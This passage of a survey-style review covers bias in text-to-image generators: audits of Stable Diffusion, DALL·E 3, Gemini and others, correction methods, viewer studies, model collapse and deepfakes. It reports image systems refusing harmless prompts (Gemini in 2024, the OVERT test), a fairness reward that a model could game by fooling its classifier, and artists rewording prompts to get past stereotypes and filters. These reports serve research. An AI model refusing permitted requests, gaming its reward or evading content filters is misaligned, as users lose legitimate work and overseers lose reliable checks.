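*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison over time, but it does not directly measure bias about social groups. The researchers tested 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024, using prompts for 100 random objects. They defined bias as adding things that the prompt had not mentioned, repeating the same additions, or failing to draw the requested object, so a model that puts an apple on a tree when the user asked only for an apple counts as more biased. By this measure, general-purpose models became less biased over the period, while models tuned for art or animation became more so.

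Progress was also uneven. On the combined score, where lower is better, Stable Diffusion improved from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in version 2.1 and −1.77 in version 3.5 Large. SDXL, released between versions 2.1 and 3.5, scored −1.45, worse than all three.

Results for images of people are less encouraging. Wilson and colleagues found that average skin tone darkened from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL, moving away from the light default that earlier audits had criticised. But skin tones for racial and ethnic identities darkened by 21%, compared with 14% on average, and the range of skin tones narrowed. SDXL also showed Black people with much darker skin than version 2.1 did, at an average lightness of 33 rather than 46.

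Doh and colleagues saw a similar narrowing from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 3.5 Medium. The newer model's pictures were more realistic, but the people looked younger and more alike. In the older model, an "unhappy" woman mainly had a sad expression, but in the newer one she also looked older and less groomed and wore no makeup. The researchers also used CLIP to compare people drawn without any trait in the prompt with people drawn as "attractive" or "unattractive". In the newer model, women drawn without a trait were closer to the attractive set, while men drawn without one were closer to the unattractive set.

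The choice of baseline also affects whether a newer model counts as better. Mucher and colleagues found that matching the US census would have meant changing the race of the person shown in an average of 45% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, compared with 31% for Imagen and Flux. Part of the mismatch arose because Stable Diffusion drew many Asian people, which brings its pictures closer to the world population. It also produced the most varied skin tones of the three models.

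The audits of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Imagen 4 Fast show that commercial models in use in 2025 and early 2026 still had strong defaults. The audits don't show whether those defaults have become stronger or weaker over time, because the researchers did not give the same prompts to the companies' earlier systems.

### What counting pictures leaves open

An audit can reveal a skew without revealing its cause, and some companies add steps that users can't see. ChatGPT, for example, rewrites a user's request before DALL·E 3 draws it. A lack of women in the pictures could therefore come from the data, the sampling settings or the rewritten prompt. Results may also depend on how researchers access the model. Weinmann and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, while Tian and colleagues used OpenAI's interface for developers.

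Audits are also weak evidence of what real users see. Researchers use short, fixed templates to compare results, and several ask for plain portraits in the style of an identity photo. Users may ask for a birthday party, a company brochure or a scene from a novel. A group's overall share of the pictures depends on how often people make each kind of request. Based on Weinmann and colleagues' figures, women would appear in 79% of the pictures if nine in ten SDXL users asked for a "person" and the rest for a "competent person", but in only 9% if those proportions were reversed.

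## Attempts to correct who appears

A developer who finds that a model draws almost no women as engineers can reweight the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. But retraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders can't do it. Most proposed corrections instead change how the model samples images, train the finished model a little further, or rewrite the prompt.

### Sampling more of what is rare

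One line of research tries to make diffusion models produce more images that are unlike most of their training data, without naming any group. Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, added heavy noise to photographs of celebrities and had a trained network estimate each original in one step. The estimates kept the pose and gender of typical faces but replaced the unusual features of other faces with common ones, because the best estimate from a very noisy picture is an average dominated by typical faces.

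Um and colleagues used the size of this error to measure how rare a picture is. They call the measure the minority score:

$$\ell(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[d(x_0, \hat{x}_0)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $\hat{x}_0$ is the one-step estimate from a noisy copy, $d$ measures how different the two look, and the average runs over the random noise. The researchers score every training image, sort the images into levels from common to rare, and train a classifier to recognise the levels in noisy pictures. Their method, which they call minority guidance, adjusts each step of generating a new picture to make the chosen level more probable.

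The researchers tested minority guidance on CelebA by comparing generated faces with the most unusual real ones, using a version of FID in which lower scores are better. Ordinary sampling scored 75.1, minority guidance 27.0, and a rival method that relied on human labels for rare features 51.7. Minority guidance made the faces somewhat less realistic, with precision falling from 0.97 to 0.89. For pictures of bedrooms, FID also improved, but recall fell from 0.16 to 0.10, so the generated rooms covered less of the range of unusual real ones.

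The extra classifier can require a lot of computing time. Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, put it at 40 days on one graphics processor for a collection of 64-pixel images. Their method needs only the diffusion model. At a given step, the program estimates the finished picture, adds noise to that estimate and denoises it to get a second estimate. A large difference between the two suggests that the finished picture will be of a rare kind, so the program adjusts the picture to increase the difference. Doing this at every fifth step can be enough.

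Um, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Boost-and-Skip*, dropped the nudging altogether. Their program starts from noise that is more spread out than usual and skips some of the earliest steps. Each change does little alone, because the starting noise normally has almost no influence on the result. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the generated samples is then

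$$1 + a^2(\gamma^2 - 1)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor that widens the starting noise and $a$ is the strength of the original picture in the noisy mixture at the step where sampling begins. At the usual first step, $a$ is close to 0 and the variance stays at 1. With $\gamma = 2$ and a later start at $a = 0.5$, it rises to 1.75. In the single-number example used earlier for truncation, the group with a 4% share would grow to about 9%.

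Boost-and-Skip therefore works like truncation in reverse. It also fits the analysis by Pfrommer and colleagues, who attributed part of the loss of small groups under guidance to starting noise that is too concentrated. On 64-pixel images, Boost-and-Skip took 65% less time than Um and Ye's method and used less than a quarter of the memory.

### Why a rare picture may not show a minority

Widening the range of a generator's output makes all unusual images more common, whatever makes them unusual. In their experiments on CelebA, Um and colleagues point to eyeglasses and hats as the rare features. They suggest in their papers that such methods promote fairness, but an ordinary portrait of someone from a small group is not necessarily a low-density sample, so the sampler may not produce more like it. Um and colleagues also warn that anyone could reverse minority guidance to suppress rare images.

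Park and Um (2026) raise a different objection in *Beyond Generative Priors*: these samplers define rarity by the generator's own training data, so they may return something that is rare only there, such as a dog on a white background. Park and Um instead measure rarity with a separate image-recognition network trained on 142 million varied pictures. Among the 25 rarest pictures it found in a small standard collection, 60% showed birds and 24% showed planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. This measure better matches what people mean by "unusual", but it does no more to include under-represented people.

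### Filling quotas while the pictures form

To change a group's share of the generated images reliably, a method has to specify the group. Many earlier methods needed thousands of labelled photographs to specify one. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) needs only a phrase for each group, such as "a photo of an old person".

The researchers use an encoder that, like CLIP, places sentences and pictures in one shared space, but it doesn't work on pictures that are mostly noise. They therefore train a small adapter, once for each generator, that uses the generator's internal activity to predict where the finished picture will be in that space.

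The program makes pictures in batches and sets quotas. For eight engineers and a target of half women, it reserves four places for women and four for men. At each step, it scores how well every unfinished picture matches each description, finds the assignment that fills the quotas with the highest total score, and nudges each picture toward its assigned group. A picture that is already starting to show a woman will usually continue to do so. Nudging alone made the faces too alike, all facing forward and centred in one example, so a second term based on Um and Ye's idea pushes the pictures away from the most typical result.

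One score measures how far the racial mix in a model's pictures is from equal shares, with 0 meaning no difference. The method reduced this score from 0.606 to 0.008 on a model that makes only celebrity portraits, and it reduced similar scores for gender, age and race to about 0.2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method can only push toward pictures the model can make, and male nurses remained hard to get. Changing one trait can also shift another, as in one test where balancing the numbers of people with and without eyeglasses changed the mix of men and women.

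Quotas also work poorly for small groups. If a group's target is 4%, its share of a batch of eight pictures is 0.32, which rounds to zero. Unless the system varied the quota from batch to batch, the correction itself would remove the group.

### Training the finished model further

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, builds the correction into the model and so avoids the extra work that steering adds to every picture. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) generate a batch of pictures from one prompt and use a classifier to estimate each person's gender, race or age. They then work out the smallest set of changes that would make the batch match a target. If nine of ten engineers are men and the target is an even split, four of the men must change to women, and the method selects the four whose faces the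 classifier scores as least clearly male. Training then makes the model more likely to produce a woman from the starting noise used for each of those four pictures.

Other parts of the training objective penalise unreal-looking faces and changes to the rest of the picture. Calculating exactly how to adjust the model failed because tiny effects grew enormous over the many denoising steps, so Shen and colleagues used a modified calculation that stays stable. Training just five artificial "words" placed in front of the prompt reduced gender bias considerably. They could also set other targets, such as 75% young and 25% old people, while balancing gender and race.

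The table uses figures that d'Audiffret and colleagues collected for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns give the distance from equal shares, and lower is better in every column.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| Quotas during sampling (d'Audiffret and colleagues) | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 110.6 to 114.7 |

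Fine-tuning nearly closed the gender gap but made the quality score, FID, much worse. That is a bad sign because this FID compares the output with a balanced set of pictures, so better balance alone should have improved it. Age balance barely changed, although Shen and colleagues had controlled age in their own tests. The version in this comparison may not have targeted age.

A newer approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, give each picture in a batch of $N$ a reward of roughly

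$$\log\frac{N - N_k}{N_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of pictures that show the same group. With nine men and one woman, the woman earns about +2.2 and each man about −2.2. With five of each, everyone earns 0. (For more than two groups, the researchers subtract the average so that balance still earns 0.) Chen and colleagues report much better balance in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with image quality still high. Because a classifier decides who belongs to which group, a model might also earn the reward with faces that fool the classifier. The paper discusses such "reward hacking" and ways to limit it.

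### Adding words to the prompt

The easiest correction is to use software that adds demographic words to the prompt before it reaches the generator, which works with any system that accepts text. In the simplest version, the software appends an instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". In a more controlled version, it writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among these prompts.

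Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, tested the controlled version on 30 occupations. The language model GPT-4o lists the relevant racial or ethnic groups, looks up their shares, and records its sources and confidence. The program then writes the prompts and divides the pictures among them according to those shares. If GPT-4o finds no reliable statistics, the program uses equal shares of six skin types.

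With ordinary prompts, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to fewer than 2% of the people in high-status jobs and to more than 48% of those in low-status jobs. When the researchers requested equal shares of each group, the figure for high-status jobs rose to 30%. They measured the remaining error as

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the observed share of light, medium or dark skin and $q_i$ is the target share, here one third. Across all 30 jobs, the average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030.

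Two earlier methods did worse than no correction. The average error was 0.378 with EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases, and 0.335 with ITI-GEN, which learns its additions from reference photographs. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis explain that captions rarely mention light skin because people take it for granted, so models respond strongly to the words "dark skin" but only weakly to "light skin".

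Nizam and Davis named racial groups in their prompts for occupations but measured skin tone, which can vary widely among people of one race. Their results show that the pictures became more varied, but not whether each racial group got its intended share. They also didn't check whether the added words changed people's clothes, surroundings or expressions.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) addresses part of this problem by accepting a reworded prompt only if it improves the balance and preserves what the user meant. A language model proposes the new wording based on about 1,200 stored facts about cultures and biases.

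### Equal shares, population shares or the user's choice

All these methods need a target, and the choice makes a large difference. In the running example, the target would be 20% for an equal split and 15% to match the group's share of the population. If the group makes up 2% of working engineers, correcting toward employment statistics would reduce its share below the 4% it has in the training images.

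Giving each group an equal share is simple and doesn't repeat past discrimination, but the shares depend on how someone draws the categories. Chen and colleagues use five racial categories, so white people get 20% of the pictures. Using the seven categories in FairFace, a widely used classifier, would reduce their share to 14% and give East and Southeast Asian people 29% between them. An equal split also makes little sense for some traits, such as wheelchair use, where it would mean showing half of all people in wheelchairs.

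Population shares avoid that absurdity but require choosing a population, such as the US or the world. Statistics can also reflect the injustice that a correction is meant to undo. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis rejected arrest records because these partly depend on how the police work, and used equal shares of skin types instead.

Nizam and Davis would let the user set the target. They claim only that a declared target lets others check the pictures against it, not that any target is correct. This is an improvement over a hidden rule, but a user can choose a bad target. D'Audiffret and colleagues point out that a control that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. Most users would probably never change the default, so the company that chose it would still decide what most people see.

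### Gemini in February 2024

None of these targets suits a prompt about specific historical people. In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people, using its Imagen 2 model, but switched the feature off within three weeks. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got racially diverse groups, and the app added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) also mentions Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. A US executive order later cited images of this kind.

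Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google paused generating pictures of people while it worked on accuracy.

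Raghavan writes only of tuning and does not quote any words added to prompts, so the post does not show whether Google had changed the model, rewritten the prompts or done both. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), and promised better testing and a stricter launch process.

### The cost in historical accuracy

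The Gemini pictures were anecdotes, but *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the same problem in other models. The researchers compiled 756 cases, each naming a historical event and a group of participants, and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders had taken part. They had DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 draw each group, with and without a phrase asking for diversity, and labelled the faces with FairFace.

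The phrases lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy about which racial groups were present from 64.9% to between 56% and 57%. Even without a phrase, its pictures contained on average 1.3 more of FairFace's seven racial groups than the historical record supports, and with a phrase they contained 2.0 or 2.2 more. Some of this excess may come from the classifier, since one mislabelled face in a crowd is enough to add a group.

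Wan and colleagues report that diversity phrases increased the divergence from the historical record by an average of 182%, but this headline figure is less reliable. The average is high because the gender figure roughly quadrupled from a very low starting level. For race, the increases were only 50% and 63%. One of the two gender results for DALL·E 3 also matches Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

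The researchers also tested having a language model look up who took part in the event and add this to the prompt. With facts from Wikipedia, DALL·E 3's accuracy about race rose to about 69%, higher than without any diversity phrase, and the excess fell to one racial group. So a system can vary who appears in images of engineers without doing the same for the Founding Fathers, provided it recognises which kind of prompt it has received.

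It is hard to tell how much correction companies apply today. Any variety Google still adds had no visible effect on race in Balestri's audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google may have removed the correction after 2024, or may apply it only in some products.

### Refused prompts and the work of getting around defaults

Needless refusal, the other fault Raghavan described, can remove a group completely. A user who gets only white teachers from the prompt "a teacher" can normally ask for "a Black teacher", but not if the system refuses prompts that mention race.

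In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Groote and Riccio cite a 2024 audit in which commercial image generators frequently blocked harmless prompts about breastfeeding or anorexia. *OVERT* (2025) tests for this kind of mistake with harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a picture of Buckingham Palace's publicly listed phone number. It sorts these requests into categories of apparent harm, including privacy, self-harm, sexual content and violence. To show that generators refuse prompts about some groups more often, a test would need pairs of prompts that differ only in the identity they name.

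De Groote and Riccio watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3 to make up to ten pictures each of people or scenes the artists expected it to stereotype or censor. Most of the problems were stereotypes rather than refusals. One artist did not expect to get a picture of gay men kissing. The model produced one, but the men were nude, while the straight couple it drew was clothed.

Rewording the prompt sometimes helped. A request for a realistic Japanese girl produced a cartoon when it included the word "kimono", but replacing the word with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" solved the problem. Telling the model what to leave out worked less well, as "No white person" and "No glasses" both failed. An artist who wanted a picture of a clothed gay man kept getting bare skin even after adding "fully clothed", and succeeded only by placing him in the mountains in winter.

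Naming a group could also bring in a new stereotype. When an artist added "Japanese" to a prompt for an AI researcher in a sunny office, the scene outside turned dark, which the artist connected with the stereotype of Japanese overwork. When another asked for a tired café owner after a long shift, blonde women often came out smiling and polished, while Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and absorbed in their work. Ten people and a few dozen pictures are too few to show how common such changes are, but they do show why a system that adds demographic words needs the check that Nizam and Davis left out. Such a system can meet its target for skin tone and still change the rest of the scene to fit a stereotype.

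Some of the effect occurred before any image was generated. A Pakistani film-maker who wanted to portray a religious figure feared that the word "prophet" would produce a caricature, and described a silhouette on a sand dune instead.

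## Effects on viewers and on later models

A generated picture can influence the people who see it and can end up in the training data of later models. Either effect could increase a skew in the pictures. Researchers have tested both effects, mostly through short experiments with people and simplified versions of retraining.

### Whom people pick after seeing generated pictures

The most direct experiment on viewers is in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

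The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black) and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, knowing that an AI had made them. The control group looked at fractals (abstract repeating patterns). Both groups then repeated the task. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which they picked the white man.

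| Pictures seen | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points |
| Fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 points |

The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, an effect size of 0.46, or a little under half a standard deviation. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task. Asian women's share of the choices fell the most, from 20.2% to 17.1%.

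The experiment shows that participants' judgements changed, but not exactly how inaccurate they became, because there is no correct percentage of clicks for white men. Participants may also have treated the pictures as information about who does the job. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational for people to learn from a system they believe is better informed than they are.

Another of their experiments traced a small bias from people to a neural network and then to new participants. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labeled the sets "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged each set before seeing the network's answer. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the final block.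 When participants saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If a picture gives no clue, always choosing the more common answer produces the fewest mistakes. This explains amplification in software that must give a single best answer, but an image generator that samples from what it has learned can keep a 53% majority at 53%.

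### Weaker effects on automatic associations

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, found no harmful effect on a different measure. The researchers told participants they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants chose 12 occupations from a menu, six associated with men and six with women, and saw four SDXL pictures of each. The researchers controlled how many of the four fitted the stereotype.

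Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. A positive score means they sorted faster when words for men, rather than words for women, shared a key with words such as "genius". The table gives the average scores from three studies with 1,881 participants in total.

| Pictures seen | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
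| None | not tested | 0.18 | not tested |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| Three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| All four reverse the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not raise the score. Pictures that reversed the stereotype halved the score in Study 1. In Study 2, the reduction was statistically significant only when compared with people who had seen no pictures, and in Study 3 it disappeared. Averaging the three comparisons with the group that saw only objects gives a reduction of about 0.04, which could be due to chance. Sim and colleagues suggest that heavy political news coverage in February 2025 may have made participants in Study 3 less receptive.

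These results are compatible with Glickman and Sharot's. Glickman and Sharot asked participants about the same job they had just seen in the pictures. Sim's team showed pictures of a dozen jobs, then tested a broad association between men and brilliance, which most people already hold. Pictures could change what people think about financial managers without changing what they think about men in general.

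In the first two studies, people who used image generators more often also scored higher on sexism questionnaires. Repeated exposure to stereotypes might cause this, but frequent users may have held more sexist views to begin with.

### How long the effects last

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long their effect lasted. The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from ordinary image searches. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had volunteers look up occupations in Google Images or Google News, then tested how strongly they associated men with science. Those who had searched for images scored significantly higher than a control group (by 0.11), but not significantly higher than those who had read text (by 0.05). According to Stanford University (2024), tests still showed some bias three days later. Generated pictures may not have an equally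 lasting effect, since people may trust a picture they know an AI made more or less than they trust search results.

Image searches can also affect views about hiring. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), cited by Sim and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people who had seen more stereotypical results favoured men more in hiring decisions. In an article for the University of California, Walsh describes a later experiment in which about 500 people searched for pictures of occupations. Those who saw women doing a job guessed a lower average age for its workers than a control group did, and those who saw men guessed a higher one. Participants also recommended younger hires for jobs they thought of as female. If employers respond in the same way, a representational harm could lead to an allocative one.

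### Judging the pictures and choosing a target

People's reactions to a biased picture depend partly on who they think made it. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment with 495 people, some of whom were told that an AI had made the pictures. Participants judged pictures of college students to be less biased when they believed this. The label had no such effect on pictures of older people, which provoked more moral outrage when participants thought an AI was responsible than when they thought a person was. People may therefore miss some kinds of bias because they believe software is objective, and be angrier about other kinds because software produced them.

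Telling people about a model's bias can lower their trust in AI outputs. In *GLEaN* (2026), participants' average trust rating fell from 3.64 to 3.13, or about 0.6 standard deviations, after they learned how a model portrayed people. The lower ratings do not show whether learning about the bias protects anyone from absorbing the stereotype.

Few people want a generator to reverse stereotypes, even though pictures that did so reduced bias in Sim and colleagues' Study 1. When participants in Study 3 were asked to choose a policy, 44% wanted pictures to match the real proportions of women and men in each job, 32% wanted equal numbers, and 18% said it didn't matter. Only 4% chose pictures that reverse the stereotype, and 1% chose exaggerated gaps.

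Support for equal numbers was weaker still in a study by Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*. They asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men or women in six categories, including CEOs, nurses and thieves. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to all women, and chose the most appropriate mix. Only 5% chose an even split for a category they believed to be uneven, while 26% chose exactly the proportion they had estimated. Another 14% wanted all ten people to be the majority gender, though they knew the real group was mixed.

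On average, participants preferred pictures that were close to what they believed but somewhat more balanced. They estimated that 80% of CEOs were men, for example, and preferred pictures in which about 66% were. Women and men gave similar answers, as did people with high and low scores on a sexism questionnaire.

Participants were matching the pictures to their own beliefs rather than to official statistics. If generated pictures change those beliefs, as they did with beliefs about financial managers, people may come to accept a skewed set of pictures as accurate. Richter and colleagues suggest that researchers look for this feedback loop. They also caution that what users prefer is not necessarily fair.

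### What people say when they cannot find themselves

The experiments above measure beliefs, associations and preferences, but not how it feels to be left out. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, studied this by interviewing 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each participant looked at 50 pictures for each of two prompts matching their own nationality or gender, such as "a person from Canada" and "a man from Canada".

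A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either set of pictures, and called the erasure of Canada's diversity "pretty sad". A woman from Bangladesh saw no women among the pictures of "a person from Bangladesh". The pictures of Bangladeshi women generally seemed accurate to her, but none looked like members of her Indigenous community, which she described as small but present.

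Other participants objected to how the pictures portrayed their group. Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaces pictures it flags as sexual with black squares, and it blocked 8 of the 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela". The Venezuelan participant was "too mad to talk" for several minutes. A non-binary participant from the UK described the people in the non-binary pictures as "women-lite", because they all looked like people assigned female at birth. Another non-binary participant, from Australia, saw feminine faces with masculine features added.

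Interviews like these are good evidence that the pictures can hurt people, but they can't show how common the hurt is or how long it lasts. The researchers spoke to no more than two people from any country, and they don't claim that the participants represent their cultures. A model can also cause this hurt without being biased. If a group makes up 1% of a country and a model matches the population exactly, a set of 50 pictures will include no one from that group 61% of the time. One man from an Indian city accepted that most of the pictures would show rural life, because most Indians live in rural areas, but he had still hoped to see one or two people like himself.

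Ghosh and colleagues also asked 133 crowdworkers to choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and arrange them by how well they matched the worker's expectations. Software scored how similar each picture was to the other 49. The picture that workers most often placed near the top ranked only 40th for similarity. The picture ranked third for similarity appeared in 74 arrangements, and workers put it in the bottom two rows in 55 of them. So the model's typical person was often very different from what workers expected. This part of the study measured surprise rather than hurt, because the workers were not judging pictures of their own group.

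### How a 4% group can vanish over generations

Later models can end up training on generated pictures because developers collect training images from the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for the damage that builds up when each model learns from the output of earlier ones. Rare cases disappear first, and if the process continues, the models can lose almost all variety.

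Chance alone can cause this, even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose that the 4% group appears in 4 of every 100 pictures a model makes. The next model trains on 100 of those pictures, and a third model trains on 100 pictures from the second. The chance that the first 100 pictures include nobody from the group is

$$0.96^{100} \approx 1.7\%$$

If that happens, the next model is trained on no pictures of the group and can't bring it back. More often the group stays in the sample, but its share changes. If only two of the 100 pictures show the group, the next model learns a share of 2%, and the chance that the following sample leaves the group out rises to about 13%. These risks add up over repeated rounds.

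| Rounds of sampling and retraining | Chance that the group has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 5 | about 28% |
| 10 | about 49% |
| 20 | about 68% |

In the end, either the group or everyone else disappears. Random changes in the group's share cancel out on average, so its average share over many repetitions stays at 4%. This means the group must take over completely in 4% of cases and vanish in the other 96%. Shumailov and colleagues give the general result that a category with initial share $q$ eventually vanishes with probability $1-q$.

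How quickly a group disappears depends on the size of the sample. If each model trained on 10,000 pictures, the group's share would typically be within about 0.6 percentage points of 4% after ten rounds, and the group would usually take thousands of rounds to disappear. Real image models train on many millions of pictures, so chance is very unlikely to remove a 4% group from a whole collection. But it could still remove the group from a category with only a hundred pictures, such as portraits of people in a rare occupation.

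A consistent bias against a group is more dangerous because a larger sample does not slow the group's decline. If sampling settings halved the group's share in every round, it would fall from 4% to about 0.1% after five rounds.

### Tests of retraining

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. They scored each model on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text. The first model, trained on the real articles, averaged 34, and later models trained without any of those articles did worse. Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the original would never have generated, so errors replaced some of the rare cases.

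Average quality scores may not reveal damage to minorities. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on generated biographies and found that gaps between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of collapse appeared, sometimes even while perplexity improved. The gaps grew most when models repeatedly trained on their own output. The experiments used text, but image developers face a similar risk because common quality scores such as FID barely change when a small group disappears from the generated images.

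*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) found that training models on earlier models' output over many generations could reduce both fairness and the representation of minority groups, even if the original data were unbiased. This fits the calculation above, in which the group disappears without a preference against it in any model.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, found that as generated pictures made up more of the training data, some biases of gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone grew and others shrank. They started with about 2.8 million captioned photographs and had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate a new picture from each caption. They then replaced between 20% and 100% of the photographs with these pictures and trained a version of CLIP on each mixture. They also ran a test with captioning models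 on COCO, a smaller collection.

Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The original photographs may have been about as biased as the generated images, so replacing them changed little. Stable Diffusion also drew many faces badly, and a model that learns from blurred faces may pick up less about gender or race. If the second explanation is right, better image generators could make the models trained on their images more biased.

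Their result is reassuring only about one round of training for models that recognise or describe pictures, because they did not train a new image generator or repeat the process. They also used real captions as prompts, which may have kept the bias down, as it did for Seshadri and colleagues. Generated pictures on the web come from users' own prompts, which are often shorter. The researchers warn that the original CLIP was trained on about 130 times as much data, so the effect at full scale is uncertain.

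*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) trained an image generator and a classifier together over several generations, using coloured digits and standard object-recognition datasets. It measured the classifier's fairness rather than who appeared in the generated pictures. A more direct test of who gets left out would retrain a text-to-image model several times on a realistic mix of photographs and generated pictures, and count the people from each group in its output after every round.

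*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It found that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A model that reproduces the proportions it learned adds little bias in each round, while one that favours the most typical answer adds more. Different image generators, or the same one with different settings, could therefore amplify bias by very different amounts.

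### Keeping real pictures in the mix

The simplest protection is to keep some of the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real articles in each generation, their language models became only slightly worse. Real data also mean that the 4% group in the calculation need not disappear permanently. Even if one sample of generated pictures contains none of its members, the next training set can still include photographs of them.

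Real data do not fully protect against a consistent tilt. Let $r$ be the group's share of the training set, and suppose that each model halves that share in its output. If a fraction $m$ of the next training set consists of original photographs, the group's new share is

$$r_{\text{next}} = (1-m)\,\frac{r}{2} + m \times 4\%$$

With no original photographs, the group's share falls toward zero. It settles at about 0.7% with 10% original photographs and at about 2.7% with 50%. A small supply of original photographs can therefore keep the group from disappearing but leave it with less than a fifth of its initial share.

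The original photographs can't correct a gap they already contain, such as the one between 4% and the group's 15% share of the population. Wyllie and colleagues propose using the loop to do so, which they call algorithmic reparation. In their simulations, they chose more representative batches of training data, which reduced the unfairness that had built up over earlier generations. Developers who tried this with pictures of people would again have to decide what share each group should have.

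## Deepfakes, their targets and their overlap with bias

The gaps described so far build up over thousands of pictures, usually unintentionally, whereas a deepfake begins when somebody chooses a person to fake. The two problems could still be linked in three ways: women may appear too rarely in high-status roles and too often in sexual pictures, models may sexualise people unprompted, and deepfake detectors may work worse for some groups.

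### What a deepfake needs and what people use it for

A deepfake needs a picture of the target, a model that can copy a likeness, and a way to share the result. The picture is rarely hard to get. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that an ordinary portrait is enough for a "nudifier", a service that turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude.

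The model behind a deepfake can be an editing tool that works from an uploaded photograph, or a general image model further trained on pictures of one person. Companies that run their own image generators can filter requests and results, though people find ways around the filters. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* that such filters do little once people can download a model and run it on their own computers.

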